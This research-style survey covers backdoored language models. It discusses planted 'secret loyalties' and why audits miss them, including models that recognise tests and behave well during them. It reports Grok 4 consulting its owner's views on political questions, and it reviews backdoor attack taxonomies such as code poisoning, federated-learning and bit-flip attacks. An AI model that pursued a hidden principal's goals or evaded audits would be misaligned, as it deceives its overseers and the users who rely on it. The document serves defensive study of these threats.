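The two dimensions can vary independently. Forethought's research note on data poisoning describes a model that is harmless until it sees a password and then pursues a hidden goal with all its abilities. An insider could put the password in the company's code or in a system prompt, and copies of the model that saw it could pass it on to other copies. A model with a political slant is nearly the reverse, since the slant affects a wide range of answers in a predictable way. Banerjee and Aarne consider a political slant the least worrying way to subvert a model because standard evaluations would probably reveal it.

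Kwon and colleagues' definition is broad enough to include some ordinary backdoors. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* (2025), on how a small group could use AI to seize power, uses the term only for systems that reliably and flexibly pursue their true controller's interests. This definition excludes models with only a few preset abnormal behaviours.

### No trigger to test

General loyalties don't fit the usual definition of a backdoor well. The loyal model in the ministry, for example, has no fixed trigger or payload.

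This model's attack success rate therefore has no obvious test set, because there is no trigger to add to the inputs. It is also hard to say which outputs should count as successes. Leaving out a memo, for example, might be sabotage or sensible editing. Clean accuracy is hard to measure too, because it assumes that some inputs leave the hidden behaviour inactive, and in this model the behaviour might be active on any input.

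A tester could instead check whether the model treats a suspected principal $p$ better than a similar actor $q$. Let $s(c,p)$ be a score from 0 to 1 for how far the model's behaviour in scenario $c$ favours $p$. The tester runs each scenario twice, with only the names swapped, and averages the difference:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c}\big[s(c,p)-s(c,q)\big]$$

Graf and colleagues used a similar test, swapping Boeing and Airbus to measure bias. But the result depends heavily on which scenarios the tester thinks of. If the model acts on its loyalty in only one scenario out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 scenarios has less than a 10% chance of including any that reveal it. A model may also show bias when nobody has planted a loyalty, since models pick up ordinary prejudices from their training text. And a model that can recognise a test may behave well throughout it.

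Many trigger detectors could also miss a general loyalty, because they search for a shortcut from some feature of the input to a fixed output, and the loyalty may not create one. The model would still have to treat the principal differently from everyone else, so researchers could look for signs of this in its internal activity. They would then have to distinguish loyalty from mere knowledge about a famous person.

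### Could anyone build a general loyalty?

Researchers have trained narrow loyalties into small open models. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), audits without access to the weights mostly missed these loyalties, but checks of the training data reliably found the poisoned examples. Nobody has publicly demonstrated a general loyalty. *Alfie Lamerton & Joe Kwon*, a page on projects at the research training programme MATS, still describes the possible breadth of a planted loyalty as an open question.

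A general loyalty is probably harder to train. A model can learn to produce gibberish after a trigger from a few hundred documents, but a loyalty has to guide its behaviour in situations that the training examples never covered. This probably takes more data, which would give filters and auditors more to find. The training could also generalise in the wrong way. An attacker who wants a model to favour Kim Jong Un on questions about Korea might get one that praises dictators everywhere, which testers would notice.

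A frontier model can already describe who Kim Jong Un is, what he wants and how a covert supporter of his would behave, so an attacker may only need to make it adopt that supporter's role. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on harmless-looking details of Adolf Hitler's life, and it began to answer as Hitler. They could also make it do so only when the prompt asked for a particular format.

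Playing a character for one answer is much easier for a model than pursuing somebody's interests for months while judging the risk of discovery. Banerjee and Aarne wrote in June 2026 that models lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency for this, but might acquire them soon. No published experiment settles how much extra training a model would need to go from playing a role to pursuing a goal.

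Some companies train a model on feedback from another AI that follows a written list of principles. An insider who secretly changed that list could alter the model's goals without writing thousands of poisoned examples, although anyone who read the altered list might notice the change.

*AI-enabled coups* said in April 2025 that it would be very difficult to put a secret loyalty into a prominent AI system unnoticed, partly because the training would take so much technical work. It predicted that this would become easier as AI systems took over AI research, and that one generation of secretly loyal systems could help make the next generation loyal too.

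### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

In July 2025, users noticed that xAI's Grok 4 sometimes looked up the views of the company's owner, Elon Musk, before answering a political question. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, describes asking the model to say in one word which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel". When another user asked the same question, Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine".

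The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports similar searches for questions about abortion and immigration, but not for a question about the best type of mango. Wording also mattered. When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok consulted a wider range of sources and produced a table of arguments for each side.

The system prompt did not mention Musk, and its instructions were to look for sources representing all parties. Willison guessed that Grok turned to Musk's views when asked for its own opinion because it could identify xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner. xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July. The company changed the prompt to require answers to come from independent analysis, not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

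Kwon and colleagues cite this behaviour as evidence that a deployed model can defer to one person. But it seems to have been unintended, and it wasn't secret, because Grok showed its searches to users. The case is more useful as a warning to future investigators. If models sometimes pick up a preference for their maker by accident, an executive who planted one could claim that it was an accident too.

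### Is a planted loyalty easier to stop than an accidental goal?

Much AI safety research concerns accidental misalignment, where training gives a model a goal that nobody intended. *How do secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations* compares this problem with a deliberately planted loyalty and finds that defenders have several advantages against the planted loyalty.

Someone would plausibly corrupt a model for only a limited number of people and organisations, whereas an accidental goal could be almost anything. A company could therefore list heads of government, its own executives and staff with access to training, and test the model for loyalty to each. For instance, testers could pose as each candidate and see whether the model becomes more willing to carry out harmful requests. If a loyal model needs to hear from its principal, it must recognise them by some signal, which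 a tester might be able to fake.

A competent attacker would expect these tests and train the model to pass them. If the loyalty depends on a password, a tester who has the right name but not the password won't detect it. Testing many candidates also produces false alarms. With 2,000 candidates and a 1% false-alarm rate, a clean model would appear loyal to about 20 people.

Some auditors may also prefer not to check whether a model secretly favours every party that could benefit. Foundation for American Innovation's *Conflict of Interest* argues that US government agencies have every reason to look for models that favour a foreign state or an AI company, but that executive branch officials have no such incentive to look for hidden objectives that favour themselves.

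Planting a loyalty also requires somebody to change the data, code or weights. The change may leave traces in logs, and the threat of dismissal or prison may deter the person from making it. In an exercise described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), auditors identified a model's hidden goal after finding the training data used to plant it. A goal that arises by accident in training has no culprit to trace or deter. But an insider, unlike a training process, can study the audit.

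The attacker also faces a version of the alignment problem, since a model with the wrong hidden goal is no use to them. If nobody can reliably give an AI a chosen goal, a sensible attacker might not risk handing power to one. *How do secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations* argues that this probably offers little protection, because some people might accept a 90% chance of losing control to the AI for a 10% chance of commanding a loyal superintelligence. If the attempt failed, everyone else would still have to deal with the resulting model.

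Models from different companies could also check one another's work as a defence, because an insider at one company probably can't corrupt the others' models. These checks protect less against accidental misalignment, since companies that use similar training methods may all make the same mistake. They would also be weaker if a state had people inside several companies, or if one company's models became so much more capable than the rest that no other model could judge their work.

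In a January 2026 research note, Forethought guessed that audits without access to the weights could probably catch a secret loyalty, but that this might change as models got better at hiding things. A few months later, such audits missed narrow loyalties, which suggests that the guess was too optimistic, at least for loyalties that rarely show in a model's behaviour.

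## How do the main taxonomies classify backdoor attacks?

Researchers developed two influential taxonomies of backdoor attacks between 2020 and 2022, when most experiments were on image classifiers. Both mainly group attacks by the stage of the pipeline at which the attacker can interfere. Later surveys have added language models and new categories, but the field still has no common terms. An insider who plants a secret loyalty has no obvious place in the standard taxonomies.

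Papers on defences often describe an attacker only by naming a category, such as "outsourced training" or "black-box". If two surveys use the same name for different attackers, a reader can't tell which attacks the defence should stop.

### Six attack surfaces

Gao and colleagues sort attacks into six categories, which they call attack surfaces, based on the stage of the pipeline each attack affects and what the attacker can do.

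| Attack surface | What the attacker controls | Label | Success rating | Checks that may still work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code poisoning | A library the developer trains with, but with no view of the data or the architecture | Black-box | High | Model before use; model and inputs during use |
| Outsourcing | The training data, the training process and the weights | White-box | Very high | The same, plus precautionary removal |
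| Pretrained | A released model, but not the user's later training | Grey-box | Medium | The same as for outsourcing |
| Data collection | Some of the training examples | Grey-box | Medium | Training data; model and inputs during use |
| Collaborative learning | One or more participants' data and models | White-box | High | Model before use |
| Post-deployment | The weights of a model already in use | White-box | Medium | Model and inputs during use |

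Precautionary removal means trying to weaken any backdoor without first testing whether there is one. The ratings are based on very different amounts of evidence. The "high" for code poisoning is based on a single paper about backdoors, by Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, while dozens of papers cover outsourcing.

Gao and colleagues list inspection of the training data as a defense only for the data collection surface, because attackers on the other surfaces never have to show the defender a poisoned example. They don't list inspection of the finished model for data collection, which is odd because a developer who trained the model has its weights and can examine them before release.

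Data collection also includes image-scaling attacks, which exploit ordinary resizing software without altering it. Many image networks accept pictures of only one size, often 224 by 224 pixels, so the training program shrinks larger photographs first. The attacker hides a small picture among the pixels that the resizing function keeps. For example, the network may receive a picture of a wolf from a file that shows a sheep at full size. An attacker could hide stickered stop signs inside photographs of 80 km/h signs, and an honest labeller would then label them as 80 km/h signs, as the attacker wants. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the model's weights or the rest of the data, but presumably has to know how the developer resizes pictures.

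### Federated learning and bit flips

Federated learning, the main form of collaborative learning, lets many participants train one model without sharing their data. Google has used it to train word prediction on people's phones. In each round, a server sends the current model to the participants, each trains it on their own data, and the server averages the results. A malicious participant can return any weights they like, so they can exaggerate their changes to offset the averaging. Suppose there are ten participants and the attacker wants to move a weight from 0.50 to 0.53. If the other nine return 0.50, the attacker returns 0.80 and the average is 0.53. In one experiment that Gao and colleagues review, a single participant in a single round installed a backdoor that worked 100% of the time immediately afterwards, although it faded as honest training continued.

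The server can't search for poisoned examples, because the arrangement is meant to keep the data from it. It could limit how far each participant may move the weights, which would block the 0.80 above, but Gao and colleagues expect a determined attacker to get around such limits easily. Some systems also hide each participant's model from the server when combining them, so nobody can pick out the malicious one. Several attackers can also divide up a trigger. For example, each trains with one of four small stickers, and the finished model responds only when the stickers appear together.

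Post-deployment attacks change a model that is already running. Programs belonging to different cloud customers often share one physical machine, and a program that reads certain rows of memory very rapidly can flip bits in neighboring rows, an effect called Rowhammer. Rakin and colleagues looked for the bits in an image network that an attacker would have to flip to plant a backdoor. They found the neurons that contribute most to the target class, computed a trigger and a malicious set of weights together, and compared these weights with the originals. On CIFAR-10, the two sets differed in 84 bits out of 88 million. They did not carry out the bit flips, and on ImageNet both clean accuracy and attack success fell noticeably. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes newer work in which flipping a single bit was enough.

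Attackers who change a deployed model in memory need to know its architecture and weights, and must get a program onto the machine running it. They avoid every check the developer made before deployment, because the change comes later. A hash of the model file on disk also still matches, because only the copy in memory has changed.

### Third-party datasets, platforms and models

Li and colleagues classify backdoor attacks by what the victim obtains from a third party. For each case, they list what the attacker and the victim control, including the training schedule (the settings and procedure of the training run) and the inference pipeline (the software that prepares inputs and passes them to the finished model).

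| What the victim gets from a third party | The attacker controls | The defender controls |
|---|---|---|
| A dataset | Training set | Training set, training schedule, model, inference pipeline |
| A training platform | Training set, training schedule | Model, inference pipeline |
| A trained model | Training set, training schedule, model | Inference pipeline, and the model if the defender has its files |

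In the table by Li and colleagues, "model" seems to mean the architecture on the attacker's side and the weights on the defender's side. They say that a dishonest platform doesn't control the model, because the customer would notice a changed structure, but that the customer does control it, because they can fine-tune it. A platform also sets the weights, however, and in *BadNets* Gu and colleagues edited some by hand.

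Li and colleagues also have a second classification, which sorts attacks by their properties and leaves aside who could carry them out. It separates attacks that poison training examples from those that don't. The second group includes attacks that edit weights and attacks that add a trigger detector to the network's structure. For the poisoning attacks, they write the attacker's aim as a single formula. With $D_p$ for the examples to be poisoned, $D_c$ for the rest, $t$ for the trigger and $w$ for the model's weights, the attacker minimises

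$$R_s(D_c)\;+\;\lambda_1\,R_b(D_p)\;+\;\lambda_2\,R_p(D_p)$$

The standard risk $R_s$ is the error rate on clean examples, and the backdoor risk $R_b$ is the share of triggered examples that don't get the attacker's label. The perceivable risk $R_p$ is the share of poisoned examples that a person or a program could recognise as malicious. Setting $\lambda_2$ to zero gives *BadNets*, whose attacker doesn't care if the poison is conspicuous. An infinite $\lambda_2$ gives the invisible attacks, in which every poisoned image must stay within a fixed distance of the original.

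The formula distinguishes poisoning methods but has no term for the attacker's access. It assumes the attacker minimises over both $w$ and $t$. A hired trainer can do this directly, but a data supplier has to leave $w$ to the developer.

### Three later schemes

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current edition of NIST's taxonomy, covers all attacks on machine learning, not just backdoors. It classifies each attack by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, knowledge, and capabilities and access.

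The index in the report by Vassilev and colleagues groups attacks mainly by goal. It puts backdoor poisoning under integrity violations for systems that make predictions, such as a sign classifier, and under both integrity violations and privacy compromises for systems that generate text or images. Both headings fit language models, since a backdoor can make one repeat a private prompt. The index also has a heading for supply chain attacks, which is based on the attack's route rather than its goal, so a backdoored checkpoint can fall under two headings at once. "Model poisoning" has three different identifiers in the index for predictive systems. In June 2025, the report's official page listed an error in that part of the index, to be addressed in a later revision.

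*Attacks in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides attacks by the stage of the model's life at which they happen. It places backdoor attacks before training, during training and at inference, when somebody uses the model. Weight attacks, a separate family, happen after training, at deployment and at inference. Adversarial examples happen only at inference.

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models*, deal only with language. They use four categories:

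- attacks on a pretrained model that the user will fine-tune in full
- attacks on a pretrained model that the user will fine-tune by a cheaper method, such as training an adapter
- attacks on a final model, which the victim uses as the attacker trained it
- attacks on large language models

The first three categories depend on what happens to the model after the attack, but the last depends on the type of model, so it overlaps with the others. For example, an attacker who publishes a backdoored large language model and expects users to train adapters for it belongs in two categories. Cheng and colleagues also separate data manipulation, such as choosing triggers and labels, from model manipulation, which includes changing the loss function.

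### Three attacks under five schemes

The next table shows how each scheme classifies three attacks: *BadNets*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's altered loss function, and Souly and colleagues' 250 poisoned documents. Gao and colleagues and Li and colleagues classified the first two themselves. The other entries follow from each scheme's definitions.

| Scheme | *BadNets* | Altered loss function | 250 documents |
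|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Outsourcing and pretrained | Code poisoning | Data collection |
| Li and colleagues | All three scenarios | No clear scenario; grouped with poisoning attacks | Third-party dataset |
| Vassilev and colleagues | Backdoor poisoning, an integrity violation | No entry of its own | Backdoor poisoning, an integrity violation |
| Wu and colleagues | During training, or before it if the attacker only supplies data | During training | Before training |
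| Cheng and colleagues | Outside their subject, but closest to a final model | Final model, by model manipulation | Large language model, by data manipulation |

The schemes disagree most about *BadNets*, the best-known attack. Gao and colleagues put it under both outsourcing and pretrained models, because it included both a hired trainer and a network retrained for Swedish signs. Li and colleagues write that it could happen in all three of their scenarios, and describe an attacker who releases a poisoned training set for victims to use. Gu and colleagues, who introduced *BadNets*, assumed a different attacker. Abbasi and colleagues, who sort attacks by how the backdoor gets in, also treat it as dataset poisoning.

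"BadNets" has come to mean stamping a patch on some images and changing their labels, a technique that several kinds of attacker could use. The original experiments also included steps that only someone training the model could take, such as changing the batch size. A paper that claims to defend against "BadNets" may therefore have tested its defense only against the patching and relabeling technique.

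In their survey, Gao and colleagues make the opposite mistake with the face-recognition attack by Chen, Liu and colleagues, greatly overstating the access it needs. They place it under outsourcing and write that the attacker has access to the training data and the model. But Chen, Liu and colleagues assumed an attacker who had access to neither and could only add a few training examples.

An attack that alters the loss function fits badly into every taxonomy except Gao and colleagues'. Li and colleagues' table has rows for datasets, platforms and models, but none for a loss function. They mention the attack under invisible poisoning, although the attacker never changes a stored training example. They also count Shumailov and colleagues' reordering of the training data as clean-label poisoning, although it changes no examples at all. This grouping is reasonable for comparing what the model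 learns from, but it would mislead a developer deciding whether to inspect the data or the code.

NIST's taxonomy includes control of the source code as an attacker capability, which Vassilev lists in slides on the taxonomy, but the index has no corresponding attack.

The 250 documents look easier to classify by method and timing, but their payload makes the attacker's goal harder to classify. Everyone would treat them as poisoned data, and they come "before training" whether that phrase means collecting the data or pretraining a language model. Vassilev's slides define an integrity violation as causing incorrect output, and an availability violation as disrupting timely and reliable access to the model. A model that writes gibberish after a trigger produces incorrect output and is also useless while the trigger is present. The index puts backdoor poisoning only under integrity and privacy,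 but an attacker who wanted to make a service unusable for customers who mention a rival company would be attacking availability.

The taxonomies also classify bit flips differently. Gao et al. and Li et al. count them as backdoor attacks when they plant a trigger. Wu et al. place weight attacks in a separate family from backdoor attacks, and Abbasi et al. group bit flips with federated learning under "parameter modification". A literature search for "backdoor" could therefore miss work under the other names.

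### What "white-box" means

The surveys agree that "white-box" means having access to a system's internals and "black-box" means not having it, but they differ over whose access the terms describe and what that access includes.

| Source | White-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | The attacker knows the training set | The attacker doesn't know the training set |
| Gao and colleagues | The attacker has access to the model | The attacker has no access to the model |
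| Cheng and colleagues | The attacker has the user's training data and the model | The attacker has only the model, or only queries it |
| Abbasi and colleagues | The defender can see inside the model, the training data or both | The defender can only query the model |

The attacker in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* has a complete copy of the model's weights but none of its training data. Li and colleagues give this as an example of a black-box attack, while Gao and colleagues put it under pretrained models, which they label grey-box. The attacker would count as white-box under the description Gao and colleagues use for adversarial examples, where a white-box attacker is one who knows the architecture and the weights.

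The attacker in *Diversity Matters* has access to the training set but not the model, the reverse of the previous case. The paper calls this black-box, but it is white-box by Li and colleagues' definition. Switching from one definition to the other swaps the two attackers' labels.

Li and colleagues argue that black-box attacks are more realistic because developers seldom share their training data. This argument is reasonable for data but doesn't apply to models, since anyone can download the weights of many of them. A reader who combined this argument with Gao and colleagues' labels would conclude that attacks on models with secret weights are the realistic ones, which neither survey claims.

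Cheng and colleagues also include a middle category, the grey-box attacker, who knows the architecture and the task but not the user's training data or fine-tuning method. Someone who publishes a pretrained model is usually in this position. The attacker uses a similar public dataset in place of the missing data.

The labels also describe only what an attacker can see, but planting a backdoor requires changing something. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's code poisoner is black-box under the definitions of Li and colleagues and of Gao and colleagues, but can rewrite the loss. An employee who can read every weight but change none would be white-box under Gao and colleagues' definition, but couldn't plant a backdoor without more access. A paper can avoid both problems by stating separately what the attacker can read and what they can change in the data, code, architecture and weights.

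### Does an attacker's power rise from datasets to models?

Li and colleagues claim that the attacker's capacities increase down their table, from datasets to platforms to models, while the defender's decrease. They conclude that an attack designed for one scenario should also work in the scenarios below it, and a defence designed for one scenario should also work in those above it.

One way to test the claim is to write each attacker as a set of powers. Attacker $B$ is at least as powerful as attacker $A$ if $B$ has every power that $A$ has:

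$$A\preceq B\quad\text{if}\quad P(A)\subseteq P(B)$$

Here $P(A)$ is the set of $A$'s powers. With the powers named in Li and colleagues' own table, the claim is true:

$$\{\text{data}\}\;\subset\;\{\text{data, schedule}\}\;\subset\;\{\text{data, schedule, model}\}$$

Each attacker has all the capabilities of the previous one, plus one more. A dishonest platform, for example, can do anything a data supplier can by slipping the same examples into the training set.

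The ranking depends on which powers the table names, however. A fuller list separates the weights from the architecture and adds the ability to test an attack on the finished product:

- $d$: supplying or altering stored training examples
- $c$: changing the computation that turns examples into weight updates
- $w$: setting the weights directly
- $a$: choosing the architecture
- $t$: testing the exact model that the victim will use, before the victim gets it

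The attackers then have these powers:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{data supplier} &= \{d\}\\
\text{code poisoner} &= \{c\}\\
\text{hired trainer} &= \{d,c,w,t\}\\
\text{publisher of a model used as released} &= \{d,c,w,a,t\}\\
\text{publisher of a model the user retrains} &= \{d,c,w,a\}
\end{aligned}$$

If the victim uses a published model unchanged, the publisher has every capability the hired trainer has, and Li and colleagues are right. If the victim retrains the model, each attacker can do something the other can't. The publisher can choose the architecture, and the hired trainer can measure the backdoor in the exact model the customer will install.

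Losing this last power seems to make attacks less successful. Gao and colleagues give pretrained models a lower success rating than outsourcing, and they review the "latent backdoor", in which an attacker prepares a face-recognition network for a person it can't yet name. The attacker links a trigger to the network's internal representation of that person's face, then removes the person from the list of answers. The backdoor starts to work if a company later retrains the network and adds that person. The attacker therefore has to guess correctly whom the company will add, which a hired trainer who knew the list of answers would not have to do. In one example, the attacker linked the trigger to the 14th of 16 layers, and success fell almost to zero if the company retrained the network from the 10th layer onwards.

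Even an attacker who controls the model isn't always more powerful than one who controls only data. A model's publisher controls the data for its original training, but someone else may supply the data for the user's later fine-tuning. Supplying the later data can be an advantage, because a long stretch of clean training can erase earlier poison, as it did in experiments by Souly and colleagues. Writing both kinds of data control as $d$ hides this difference.

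The data supplier and the code poisoner can't be ranked, because neither $\{d\}$ nor $\{c\}$ contains the other. One objection is that malicious code can make its own poisoned examples in memory, so a code poisoner can in effect do everything a data supplier can. If that were true, the code poisoner would be the stronger attacker.

But data suppliers and blind code poisoners can each do something the other can't. Suppose an attacker wants the face recognition system on an office door to identify them as a particular employee. A data supplier who controls labels can add photographs of the attacker under the employee's name. A blind code poisoner works through the loss function, which receives labels only as numbers, so they don't know which number belongs to that employee or whether the company even employs that person. However, the code poisoner, unlike the data supplier, has no poison budget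 and can rebalance the two losses during training.

Data poisoning and code poisoning also threaten different developers. A company that writes its own training code but collects text from the web is exposed to whoever supplies the data, and can protect itself by filtering that data. Filtering doesn't protect a company that checks all its data but trains with public libraries, because an attacker can poison the library code. That company can compare the loss with an independent calculation, which wouldn't protect the first company.

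Gao and colleagues write that code poisoning has "the weakest attack assumption", because the attacker sees neither the data nor the architecture. That is true of what the attacker can see, but probably not of what the attacker can do, since they rate the success of code poisoning "high" and that of data collection only "medium". They also point out that code poisoning could reach the most victims, because so many developers share the same libraries. Ranking attacks by reach gives a third order, since a code poisoner can affect thousands of developers but has less power over each one than a hired trainer has over a few customers.

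The remaining two surfaces don't fit into a single ordering either. A participant in federated learning controls their own data, training and weights, but the server averages their result with those of the other participants. An attacker who flips bits in memory acts after every other attacker and every check, but may be able to change only a few bits.

### Budget, delivery and combined attacks

None of the five schemes classifies attacks by the attacker's budget. Li and colleagues record the poisoning rate, but as a measure of stealth, reasoning that a smaller share is harder to notice. Every scheme puts the 250-document attack and the main attack by Hu and colleagues in the same category, although the second used more than 200 times as much poisoned text. The schemes also leave out money and computing power, which can determine whether an attack is practical. An early attempt to backdoor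 a face-recognition network by searching for weights to change needed a huge amount of computation and succeeded at most half the time.

The surveys disagree about what access a backdoor attacker needs once the model is in use. Li and colleagues write that the attacker needs no additional control at that stage, whereas Vassilev and colleagues assume control of the inputs. The disagreement is partly about terminology, because Li and colleagues mean control of the software that processes an input, which an attacker doesn't need in order to use a sticker as a trigger. Gao and colleagues' table has a column for how freely the attacker can choose the trigger. They treat delivery separately, distinguishing digital attacks, which alter the image file, from physical ones, in which the attacker can only put an object in front of the camera.

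Abbasi and colleagues come closest to covering delivery, with a category for attacks that inject something at inference. It includes a method by Nguyen and Tran in which a second network generates a different trigger for each image. To use the backdoor, the attacker needs that network and must be able to alter the image. Abbasi and colleagues also list the method under dataset poisoning, which understates the access it requires. Li and colleagues point out that the attacker must control the training loss, so access to the dataset alone is not enough.

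Attacks that need several points of entry are particularly hard to classify by a single one. Abbasi and colleagues describe work by Dong and colleagues in which the attacker releases a model that behaves normally but is prepared so that later flipping one bit activates the backdoor. The attacker must both publish the model and share a server with the victim. An inspection before deployment would find no working backdoor, and a defender who assumed the model was unprepared would expect the attacker to need many flips.

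TrojanNet, an attack designed by Guo and colleagues, has a similar structure. The attacker trains one set of weights to do two unrelated tasks, such as recognising traffic signs and recognising faces, with the weights in a different order for each. Malicious software on the victim's machine then uses a secret key to rearrange the weights in memory. Gao and colleagues classify the attack as post-deployment because the weights are rearranged after the model is deployed. Li and colleagues classify it by its use of the weights. Neither category reflects that the attacker must also have trained the model. Wu and colleagues warn that isolated defences won't stop coordinated attacks at several stages, and call for monitoring throughout a model's life. In the notation above, an attacker who acts at two stages has the union of two sets of powers, and a defender has to consider them together.

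Insiders also have no category of their own in any of the schemes. Gao and colleagues mention inside access only to note that data-collection attacks don't need it. An employee who can edit the training data and approve code changes has at least $\{d,c\}$, which places them above both the data supplier and the code poisoner. Two employees with the same job title may have different sets. Insiders may also know how the company's filters and audits work, and none of the five letters covers that knowledge.

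The schemes also focus on data and weights, and less on architecture. Li and colleagues include attacks that attach a small trigger-detecting network to an existing model, which Gao and colleagues note a user can expose by checking the architecture against its specification. But a downloaded model comes with other files, and the attacker in *BadTemplate* changes only one of them, the chat template, leaving the data, weights and architecture unchanged. The nearest of Gao and colleagues' attack surfaces is "pretrained", but the checks they suggest for it concern the model and its inputs, and a user could carry out most of them without opening the template.

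The malicious compiler in *ImpNet* is just as hard to classify. It is altered code, but it doesn't train anything, and it can add a backdoor after the developer has finished inspecting the weights. Calling it code poisoning would suggest that the developer should test the loss function, which the attack doesn't change.

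## How realistic are the threat models that researchers assume?

A taxonomy lists what an attacker might control, but not how often companies expose it to attackers. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry and compared their answers with the assumptions in published attacks. Most respondents worked for companies based in Europe or North America, and about half had models in production. The survey ran from April to July 2023 and excluded people who only used products such as ChatGPT. It therefore describes ordinary companies that build their own models better than it describes today's frontier developers.

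### Outside data, models and code

| What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|
| They use open-source code | 88.8% |
| They fine-tune models from third parties | 48.1% |
| They use no third-party models | 24.3% |
| None of their training data comes from public sources | 30.3% |
| Outsiders can access their training data | 6.6% |
| Outsiders can access their training data and submit inputs to the model | 4.7% |

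Nearly half of the respondents were exposed to attack by a dishonest publisher of pretrained models, and far fewer to attack by someone who could edit their training data directly. By contrast, only 12 of the 32 backdoor papers in an earlier review of computer vision studied a victim who fine-tunes somebody else's model. Respondents were most often exposed through open-source code, and attackers have already compromised some of the packages that AI developers use.

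Grosse and colleagues treat the 4.7% as the share of systems open to a standard backdoor attack, which is probably an underestimate. An attacker can poison data at its public source before a company collects it, and 10% of the respondents who kept their training data closed still took more than three quarters of it from public sources. The attacker also doesn't always need to submit inputs, because some triggers can come from ordinary users or the weather.

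### How much of the data can an attacker alter?

In 20 of the same 32 papers, the attacker altered between 10% and 30% of the training data, and in the other 12, less than 10%. In the survey, at most 10.7% of respondents took between 10% and 30% of their data from public sources. Most took either less or much more. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers are too generous to the attacker.

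This comparison understates the gap, because a company that takes 40% of its data from the web hasn't given any one attacker control of all of it. But the criticism applies more to the experiments than to the threat, since poisoning 10% of the data in an experiment doesn't show that the attack needs that much. Narcissus worked with 25 images out of 50,000, and the gibberish backdoor worked with 0.00016% of the training text.

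High poisoning rates are a bigger problem in research on defences, because a defence that detects heavy poisoning may fail when only a few examples are poisoned. In the 183 defence papers reviewed in *SoK*, the most common poisoning rates were 1% and 5%. Only about 5% of the papers tested a rate as low as 0.5%.

### Measuring how much poison a pipeline tolerates

Instead of assuming a rate, a developer could measure how much poison its own training process tolerates. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023), in *Mithridates*, propose a way to do this without knowing which backdoor an attacker will choose:

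1. The developer makes a deliberately easy backdoor, with a random pattern that covers 5% of each input.
2. The developer trains the model repeatedly with different amounts of this poison and records the attack success rate each time.
3. The developer finds the "resistance point", the poisoning rate at which success is about halfway between its lowest and highest values.
4. The developer searches for training settings, such as the learning rate and batch size, that raise the resistance point without losing much accuracy.

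With $S(r)$ for the attack success rate at poisoning rate $r$, the resistance point $r^\circ$ satisfies

$$S(r^\circ)\;\approx\;\tfrac{1}{2}\big(S(0)+S(1)\big)$$

The pattern is large so that the model learns it from very few examples. A realistic backdoor should need more poisoned data, so the resistance point is a rough lower limit on how much an attacker needs. An attacker could use an even larger trigger, but Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call this pointless because an adversarial patch of that size would have the same effect.

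The table shows the resistance points before and after the search. The numbers of examples follow from the sizes of the datasets.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Resistance point | Poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST, clothing | 92.7% → 90.5% | 0.035% → 0.120% | 21 → 72 |
| CelebA, smiling faces | 92.8% → 91.4% | 0.031% → 0.121% | 50 → 197 |
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | 89.3% → 86.5% | 0.006% → 0.032% | 3 → 16 |
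| ImageNet, photographs | 57.9% → 54.6% | 0.004% → 0.010% | 51 → 128 |
| RTE, pairs of sentences | 70.2% → 68.9% | 0.402% → 1.566% | 10 → 39 |

With better settings, the attacker needed between 2.5 and 5.3 times as many poisoned images, but 16 images are still easy to supply. Larger gains in resistance greatly reduced accuracy. On CIFAR-10, raising the resistance point about ninefold lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points, and raising it a hundredfold lowered it by 42. The settings that resisted poison also did worse on a class with few examples, because settings that keep a model from learning rare patterns also keep it from learning some legitimate ones.

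The new settings also helped against four more realistic backdoors on CIFAR-10, which needed about three to four times as much poison as before. This supports using one easy backdoor as a stand-in for others, but doesn't prove that every real attack needs more poison. The method covers only poisoned data, not altered code or a backdoored starting model. The search trained 99 models in its first stage and 360 in its second, which is practical for a small classifier that trains in ten minutes but not for pretraining a frontier language model.

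### Defences beyond the small benchmarks

Most published defences have been tested under easy conditions. About 73% of the papers in *SoK* used MNIST's handwritten digits or CIFAR-10's small photographs, and about 20% used ImageNet. The newest of the five most frequently tested attacks dated from 2021. Only 58% of the papers considered an attacker who adapts to the defence.

*SoK* then tested about 15 of the defences against five attacks, using four network designs and three datasets. On MNIST, a defence called PDB kept accuracy at about 99% and attack success below 10%, but it failed completely on ImageNet. Only Metasift worked on ImageNet, with accuracy of 66% to 80% and attack success of 1% or less. The others either left the backdoor working or ruined the model.

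Metasift left models with an average accuracy of only 9% to 13% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, so success on a large dataset doesn't guarantee success on a smaller one. The experimenters used each defence's default settings and acknowledge that this probably made several look worse than they are. But a company that doesn't know which attack it faces would also have trouble choosing better settings.

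Some defences lowered accuracy even when the training data contained no poison. On clean CIFAR-100 models, average accuracy ranged from 82.4% with one defence to 3.6% with another. Most of the published papers did not discuss this case.

Small datasets can be realistic. More than half of the practitioners in a survey by Grosse and colleagues worked with between 10 and 1,000 features per example, a range that includes the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit. Datasets like ImageNet were uncommon. A company with small inputs might learn more from a test on similar data than from one on ImageNet.

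### What TrojAI tested

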